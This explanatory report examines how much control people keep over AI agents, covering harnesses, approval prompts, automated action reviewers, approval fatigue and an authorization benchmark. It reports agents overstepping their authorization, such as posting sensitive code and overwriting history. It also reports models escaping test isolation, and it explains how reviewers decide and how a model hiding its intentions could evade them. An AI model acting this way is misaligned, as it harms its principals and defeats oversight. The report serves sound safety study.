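# How much operational control humans retain over AI agents that remember, spend, deploy and improve themselves

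## What does it mean to control an AI agent's operations?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the next question after each reply, an agent keeps working, sometimes for hours, and its mistakes can empty an account or take down a website. Many agents now keep notes from one session to the next, some hold payment cards or can change software that other people rely on, and a few can rewrite their own instructions. Operational control is the principal's practical ability to see, authorise, limit, stop and reverse what such an agent does.

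The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by a language model directing its own processes and tool use. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, uses a narrower definition. Its autonomous agent keeps its state between interactions, makes plans of several steps, uses outside tools, and can act without a human approving each step. The companies' broader definitions don't include that last condition, so they leave people to choose how often an agent must ask for approval, and much of the question of control depends on that choice.

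### A model in a loop

A language model on its own can produce text, but it cannot order stock or edit a web page. It acts through a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and applies permissions. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, compares the model to a draught horse that supplies the strength, and the harness to the tack that ties the horse to its cart and directs that strength.

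An agent runs a hypothetical online tea shop. It keeps a memory file of details such as which supplier delivers late. It may spend up to 50 dollars per purchase and 200 dollars a day. It can change the live website, including prices, and edit the file that holds its own instructions. The owner has another job and gives the shop 20 minutes a day. Ordinary people already have agents with this kind of access. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions over WhatsApp and similar apps, has system-level access to its user's computer. Li and colleagues credit it with first bringing autonomous agents to people without technical skills.

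Each round of the shop agent's loop follows the same steps. In the version that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the harness first assembles a system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the conversation. It describes who the agent is, what it remembers, how its tools work and which rules apply. The harness then adds the conversation so far and sends everything to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, such as an order for $40 worth of tins. If it returns a request, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the conversation, condenses the conversation if it has grown too long, and starts the next round. The loop ends when the model delivers an answer.

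So every order and edit the model makes in the shop passes through other software, which can block it. Macedo's definition of a harness requires a loop, tools, some management of what the model reads, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A card that declines purchases over 50 dollars meets that last requirement, but a written instruction to stay under 50 dollars does not, because the model can ignore it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) also distinguishes written guidance, which the model reads, from enforcement, which requires a mechanism outside the model's discretion.

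They also separate two kinds of enforcement that a product description may lump together as one "security layer". A sandbox limits which parts of the computer and network the agent can reach. Permissions determine what it may do within those limits without asking. Each can fail while the other holds. An agent confined to the website's folder can still delete every product page in it, and no approval rule will contain a process that has escaped the sandbox.

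Changing the harness can change results considerably even when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 percent on a mobile-app programming benchmark under one harness and 12 percent under another. The harness can also affect safety results. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems outside the exercise. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how readily its models do this, and reported that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. Gertler and colleagues caution that this figure applies only to that evaluation.

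### Who holds the parts

The harness is one part of an agent's operational machinery, which is everything around the model that lets it act. The AI company that trained the model usually also runs it, while several parties tend to run the rest.

| Part | What it gives the agent | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The loop, the tools, the permission checks | The maker of the agent product; the principal sets some options |
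| Instructions and code | Standing rules and working methods | The maker writes one layer and the principal another; some agents can edit them |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The maker's servers, or a file on the principal's computer |
| Credentials | Keys, tokens and passwords that open other systems | The service that issues them; the principal passes them on |
| Money | A card, account or wallet | A bank or payment company, on the principal's behalf |
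| Computers | Somewhere to run | A cloud company, the maker or the principal |
| Release system | The route by which new pages or code go live | A hosting company or code platform |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and 23 were fully closed, so customers could not inspect the harness. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze, for example, to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use they will make of it, and they cannot examine the underlying model. The tea shop's owner is in much the same position, with more parties involved. If the agent starts overspending, the quickest way to stop it may be through a card company that does not know an agent is using the card.

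### Five abilities

Seeing means finding out what the agent did while that information is still useful. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products gave detailed traces of the agent's actions, while 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users once they reached a rate limit.

To authorise is to decide what the agent is allowed to do, which can be much less than what it can do. The shop agent can put the whole catalogue on sale at one cent, though nobody authorised that. A principal can authorise actions one at a time, through an approval prompt that a human must answer before the action runs, or authorise categories of action in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation.

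Limiting an agent means setting a bound that holds whatever the model outputs. Stopping it means halting the agent or revoking a credential. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four that run on their own had none. Reversing an action means putting things back as they were, which often depends on people outside the arrangement. A deleted page can be restored from a backup, but a supplier who has shipped the tins may not want them back.

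Suppose the card company enforces both spending limits, the hosting service keeps old versions of the site, and the owner has set up no approval prompts. The owner then has the following abilities over the agent's four powers.

| Power | See | Authorise | Limit | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Yes, by reading it | Blanket permission only | No | Yes, by removing write access | Partly: deleting a note does not undo what the agent did because of it |
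| Spending | Afterwards, on the statement | In advance, by amount | Yes: 50 and 200 dollars | Yes, by cancelling the card | Partly: depends on refunds |
| Live website | Afterwards, by comparing versions | Blanket permission only | No | Yes, by revoking the login | Partly: old pages return, orders already placed remain |
| Own instructions | Current text only | Blanket permission only | No | Yes, by making the file read-only | Only if the owner kept a copy |

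Spending is the only power with a real limit, but the agent can still spend twice its daily allowance between the owner's checks. If the allowance is 200 dollars and resets at midnight, and the owner checks each day at noon, the agent can spend 200 dollars before midnight and another 200 before the next check.

An owner may also be able to control an agent in principle but lack the time to do it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes a similar case, an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence around the clock, dozens of items an hour. At two dozen actions an hour, the shop agent would take 576 a day, and 20 minutes of review would allow about two seconds for each. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern is too coarse to prevent harms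 that show up late.

### Alignment and liability

Control differs from alignment, which concerns whether the agent's goals are the ones its principal would want. Anthropic lists "keeping humans in control" and "aligning with human values" as separate principles, and the shop example illustrates why. If the shop's owner gives a thrifty, well-meaning agent a card with no limit, the agent is aligned but the owner doesn't control its spending. The owner has some control over an agent that tends to buy pointless gadgets if it has only the 50-dollar card, even though that agent is misaligned. Alignment can usually make up for missing control because a well-aligned agent rarely tests its limits, but the owner then learns how good the alignment was only after it fails.

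Control does not guarantee good conduct either. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a hypothetical commander who uses an autonomous weapon to gain a military advantage, despite knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack is a crime even though the weapon is under human control.

The same two philosophers point out that some kinds of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The shop owner might therefore have to pay for something they could not have prevented however closely they watched the agent. Baum and colleagues defend a similar moral view, that a principal must answer for what the agent does regardless of fault, because the principal had the chance to take precautions before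 it started. This gives an injured customer someone to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't make the agent easier to stop.

### Five roles for the user

How much control a principal keeps over an agent depends partly on the agent's design. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's autonomy as separate from its capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a simple one run unattended. The paper sorts agents by the role left to the user and illustrates every role with the same example, a user's request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

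A user acting as an operator plans the work and asks the agent to help with parts of it. For example, the user opens a search engine and the agent suggests queries, but the agent does nothing until the user asks or approves. Microsoft Copilot was an example in June 2025. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any point. The user might edit the agent's plan, have it read reports, and do the data analysis themselves. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, belonged in this category despite its name. A consultant gives the agent direction and feedback while it plans and carries out most of the work. The agent asks the user which literature to pursue and takes requests for changes, as Gemini Deep Research did.

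The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It might ask for a password at a login page, or for approval of a report format it has already chosen. Devin, a software-engineering agent, fell into this group. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. The AI Scientist, a system for automated research, was the example for this role. An agent of this kind would turn the same request straight into a finished report with code and charts.

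Feng and colleagues list the controls that each role must have, from approval before any action to an off switch. None of these controls can undo an action that has taken effect. For example, an observer of the tea shop could halt the agent within seconds, but the shop could still have a hundred orders at the wrong price.

One product can also put the same person in several roles. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from collaborator to approver, depending on the task. Businesses that build an agent with Breeze work closely on the design, then become observers once it runs on automatic triggers. The shop owner is an approver for purchases above 50 dollars, where the agent cannot continue without asking, and an observer for everything it does to the website. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure of their role in the work, and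 some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

### Tracking and tracing

A person's role determines which buttons they can press, but it is harder to say whether pressing them amounts to control. This question first became urgent with weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many states and scholars agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but had no theory of what that meant. One loose answer was to require an operator somewhere "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this too weak because the operator has partial information and little time, and people tend to accept what a machine presents.

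Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions in its place. The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. Good results do not prove that a system meets this condition. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to rely on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

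The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold that person accountable for it. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who could not drive well at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having started to drink. Neither condition requires a human decision at the moment of action, so an unattended agent could in principle satisfy both.

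The two conditions alone do not determine whose reasons count when the tea shop's owner, its customers and the agent's maker want different things. Some reasons are also much harder to track than others. Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons close to an action, such as refunding this customer now, from distant ones, such as wanting to run a shop that people trust. A self-driving car can brake and merge faultlessly and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A card limit cannot express a reason like that. An employee learns such reasons from colleagues and from years in a trade, but an agent needs them spelled out, so Baum and colleagues would have the principal write down rules and values beforehand, along with the conditions for handing a decision back. If these remain text for the model to interpret, they depend on its obedience, which Macedo's test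 excludes. Control over anything subtler than a sum of money therefore still depends to some degree on alignment.

Both conditions can fail even when a person is present throughout. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They also describe a case in which nobody meets the tracing condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

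The same thing can happen at the tea shop. Suppose the owner, nervous about prices, switches on an approval prompt for every price change. The agent's method is to match a rival site. One evening the rival mistakenly lists its best tea at a tenth of the usual price. The agent proposes to match it, and the owner, on a train, taps "allow" as on the previous forty evenings. The owner wanted to match the rival to keep customers without losing money, but the agent proposes the same price even if every tin sells at a loss, so tracking fails. The owner believes that the agent checks each price against cost, and nothing in the product's documentation corrects this. The developer knows that the agent has no access to costs, but assumes that whoever taps "allow" has looked them up. So tracing also fails, even though a human approved every change.

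More prompts would not have helped. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that designers can also change the surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. Similarly, a price floor set at cost in the shop's software would keep the agent from selling below cost, without taking any of the owner's 20 minutes. The owner would still need someone to explain what the agent can and cannot look up.

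## How closely do people supervise agents, and does approving each action work?

Most of the evidence on supervision comes from programmers, because they adopted agents early and in large numbers. This evidence may make supervision look easier than it is in other kinds of work. A programmer can test an agent's code before anyone relies on it, whereas the tea shop's owner may learn that a refund was a mistake only after the money is gone.

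### How long agents run before anyone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its API, which other businesses use to put Claude in their own products. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it could not link the 998,481 tool calls it sampled from the API into sessions. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data.

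A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it, along with better models.

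Users also turn to automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with every action approved automatically about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. Part of the increase in interruptions may arise because users who are asked to approve every action can simply refuse one, so they seldom need to interrupt. People who disliked working this way may also have given up before their 750th session.

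In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done properly, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

On the API, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The 73 percent is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none and almost never missed one who was there. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex. The 0.8 percent still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and the remaining actions can be reversed only if somebody notices in time.

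*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides later data from outside the company. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Its figures below are for Claude Code alone, which supplied about 69 percent of the data.

| Measure | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, February to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
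| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | About 4.5% |
| Turns in which the agent stops to ask | More than users interrupt, on complex tasks | About 3% |

The two studies differ on who stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and presented this as a form of oversight. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with far fewer pauses than Anthropic had reported. The programmers they studied also objected to the agent's output after about 46 percent of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. These volunteers were early adopters and may be more critical than most users, but they were clearly looking at the results, which get more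 attention than the actions that lead to them.

### What people do with approval prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before most commands and file changes. Users accepted 97 percent of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They accepted only 61 percent of the work plans that Claude presented for approval.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 percent of the commands are harmless, a careful reader will accept 97 percent of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. Acceptance rates for plans are not a clean comparison either, because a user may reject a plan just because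 they prefer another design.

Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. About 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Many have written standing rules that allow anything run through the programming language Python, which is nearly as permissive. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users doing the same. They conclude that people switch to full access because they tire of the prompts, and that switching also removes the sandbox.

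Two surveys suggest that many software practitioners approve agents' requests without reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both reviewing code and approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Both samples were self-selected, but someone could plausibly review code carefully and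 still approve actions carelessly, because code stays on the screen to be read, while a command that deletes data may leave no visible trace.

This wearing down of attention is known as approval fatigue, but it is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but accepting it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that prompts for single commands, the most common kind in real products, give the user the least information, and that prompts for plans and file edits give much better information. That may explain some of the gap between 97 and 61 percent. Even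 a well-written prompt has limits, because the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside that action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A 40-dollar refund at the tea shop looks fine unless the owner remembers that the same customer had one yesterday.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then tested auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place, on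 the same commands.

The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the reviewer blocked 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of commands that only one side caught, and the other figures were calculated from these by subtraction.

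| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either of them could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Including the human therefore stops only six more commands, a little over half a percentage point, and requires the human to answer every prompt in the session.

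Together, the testers and the reviewer would have caught slightly more if their misses had been unrelated. Testers missed 86.4 percent and the reviewer 11.0 percent, so both would have missed 0.864 × 0.110, or 9.5 percent, and the pair would have caught 90.5 percent. They caught less because the testers refused only 5 percent of the commands the reviewer let through, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. A second check is valuable when it catches what the first misses, but the reviewer also blocked most of the commands these testers refused.

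It also matters who makes the final decision. If the reviewer's blocks were only advice, and testers then decided exactly as they did in the experiment, only the 137 commands that both refused, or 13 percent, would be stopped. The tired testers would have undone nearly all of the reviewer's work. A warning would presumably make people check more carefully, but perhaps still not carefully enough.

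*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people block an agent's overreach when they are asked to approve its actions. The study's 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6 percent of the seven. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the seven and approved the rest.

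A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt arrived, and they usually approved the action then.

Still, 59.6 percent is far higher than 13.6 percent. Yan's participants read a plain-language description of each action, saw at most 18 prompts, and had good reason to refuse more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a long run of ordinary ones. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but they are consistent with approval working tolerably well when prompts are few and readable and refusing is normal. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires,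 and similarly finds that past a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions makes the outcome less safe. The tea shop's owner would do better to review only refunds than to review every action and reach the bad refund as the sixtieth prompt of the day.

Anthropic's test has several limitations that make the exact size of its result doubtful. The testers worked in a throwaway environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they had less reason to be careful about clicking "allow". On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The 89 percent score covers only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

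Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in the post that announced auto mode as the default. It had a commercial interest in the result, since the same post reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Its supporting evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those under auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the sessions.

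None of this seems likely to reverse a result of 800 to 6, but it leaves open how much better a programmer would do with a real database at stake.

### How the automated reviewer decides

Auto mode reviews only some of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files without review, and can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can see and undo the changes. Shell commands, web requests and starting sub-agents (agents that the first agent directs) go to the reviewer unless a narrow rule already allows them. The reviewer, a model, first gives a one-word verdict under instructions to err towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning in writing, and its second verdict is final.

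The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving an action. It also removes the contents of web pages and files, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate check scans those contents to protect the agent. But if an agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it.

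A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

The reviewer's error rate depends heavily on the test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently compares Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. The table shows its results beside the companies' own, including those from attacks devised by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

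| Test | Product | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Claude Code | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Claude Code | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary actions | Claude Code | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: Apollo's attacks, after improvements | Claude Code | 7%, down from 12% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic cases of overstepping | Codex | 9.7% | – |
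| Yang and colleagues: deliberately ambiguous tasks | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| The same | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| The same | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number" because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the PR's history.

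The results of Yang and colleagues show the same weakness. In one of their tasks, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't mention that it may delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules to the request, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and the reviewers also blocked fewer acceptable actions. Switching to stronger models brought no consistent improvement. The reviewers lacked information about what the user had authorised, which only the user could provide.

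Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. Even with the rules spelled out, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

These findings also mean that the tester experiment probably understates what an informed human could add, provided that person reads the prompt. The reviewer is good at catching commands that are dangerous on their face, but much worse when the danger depends on who owns the files. A principal often knows who owns them, but Anthropic's testers, who were working in an unfamiliar environment on somebody else's project, did not.

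Automated review has nevertheless spread quickly. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, although the published safety data cover only Claude Code. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has made its own reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines and that about 7 percent of chats involve an interruption. Of a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have paused for a human's decision under manual approval, compared with three under automated review.

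Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer provides no guarantees and would not protect against a model that strategically hid its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look benign.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that "oversight degrades the overseer", a slower kind of damage than the fatigue a reviewer can relieve with a break. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can check them, so people resort to shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads well. They also do less of the underlying work and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. The paper argues that current products make this worse by leaving users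 to do the overseeing with few tools for it.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less prepared that person is for the rare emergency that still needs a human. Later researchers named parts of this problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency is paying less attention because a machine usually works. An operator who is "out of the loop" has lost situation awareness, meaning they no longer understand what is happening or what it implies, and cannot take over quickly.

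The evidence that agents cause such a decline is uneven. Anthropic's experiment shows attention failing within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for a loss of skill over months comes mainly from studies of other AI tools, programmers' accounts, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. People are certainly exposed to agents, as Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, but none of these studies tested the same supervisors before and after a year of working with agents.

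They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which make the next reviewer even less careful.

Some of the proposed remedies make people think before they approve an action. A user might have to write down a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky step. Other remedies reduce the number of approvals by setting firm limits on what the agent may do without asking, grouping related changes for a single review, and automating checks that need no judgement. Employers would add breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them practise regularly without AI. They would also stop rewarding sheer volume of output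 and prevent anyone who benefits from an action from approving it.

The proposal easiest to test is the canary, a known error planted in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. A reviewer who misses it could be given a rest or retraining. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test on 1,053 people, and a company could run the same test on its own staff, who have knowledge of their own systems that the testers lacked. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. Much of the list also assumes an organisation. The tea shop's owner has nobody to rotate with, and both approves the agent's sales and profits from them.

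Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks for authorisation, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, but explanations draw on the same limited attention and can inspire unwarranted trust. A third is that alignment will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that much alignment training depends on human ratings, and so inherits the raters' lapses.

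Anthropic takes a more relaxed view in its February study, arguing that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. It advises governments against requiring a human to approve each step, which would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The tester experiment supports that advice, at least for long runs of terse prompts. Mitchell and colleagues would have few objections, since they also want to save human attention for the decisions that need it.

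The main disagreement is over what happens to people who are seldom asked to approve actions. Intervening requires the abilities that Mitchell and colleagues expect to fade. In auto mode, the harness prompts the user after three blocks in a row. The user may have been doing something else for 40 minutes, and must now judge a situation in which the agent keeps proposing actions that the reviewer considers dangerous. Yan's second group had a much easier task. They had followed the agent through a session of about 11 minutes, with every action described in plain language, but they still approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions that the model referred to them.

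## Do agents stay within the limits they are given?

When nobody is watching, a limit holds only if software enforces it, as with the tea shop's card, or the agent chooses to respect it. Much of what an owner wants can only be given as written or spoken instructions. A payment system can't check whether a refund is fair, for example. Many other limits are never stated. An owner who asks for a summary of last month's complaints assumes that the agent won't reply to the complaints.

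### A benchmark built from real oversteps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested mostly unspoken limits of this kind in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions, gathered from forums, social media, news reports, policy documents and research papers. For each case they wrote an "authorization contract" that lists the principal's instruction, the criteria for finishing the task, and the actions the principal did not authorise. In one case, a programmer wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finishes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it is not authorised to post through the programmer's account. In a test run, an agent reported the correct fix and also posted a reply containing sensitive code. The contract makes it possible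 to score task completion and overstepping separately.

The researchers then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce 242 more tasks, for a total of 286 in ten fields, including healthcare, travel and finance. Every task contains something that pushes the agent towards the unauthorised action. In 168 tasks the push is benign, such as a vague request, an expired instruction that is still in memory, or an approved procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. In the other 118, a malicious third party has planted a command or a forged approval. The agent can always finish the task in an authorised way, but no software blocks the unauthorised action, and the researchers left out any material that would reveal the boundary. The agent can contact its principal, played by another model, which never starts the exchange and refuses any unauthorised action the agent proposes.

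Four models ran in three harnesses at both low and high reasoning effort, making 24 configurations. Each configuration ran every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

Agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, 10.5 percent, at high effort in OpenAI's harness. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest, 26.6 percent, at the same effort in the same harness. The table's two pressure columns compare 87 matched pairs of tasks, with one malicious and one benign task in each pair.

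| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Overstepped, malicious pressure | Overstepped, benign pressure | Consulted the principal before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 11.7% | 18.4% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 16.5% | 21.6% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 24.9% | 28.7% | 30% |
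| All | 19.3% | 19.1% | 17.6% | 23.5% | 32% |

Extra reasoning hardly changed the overall rate of overstepping, though it made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more. Agents overstepped about as often in the runs they completed (19.1 percent) as in those they didn't (106 of 537, or 19.7 percent). A principal who judges an agent by its finished work would therefore miss most of the overstepping.

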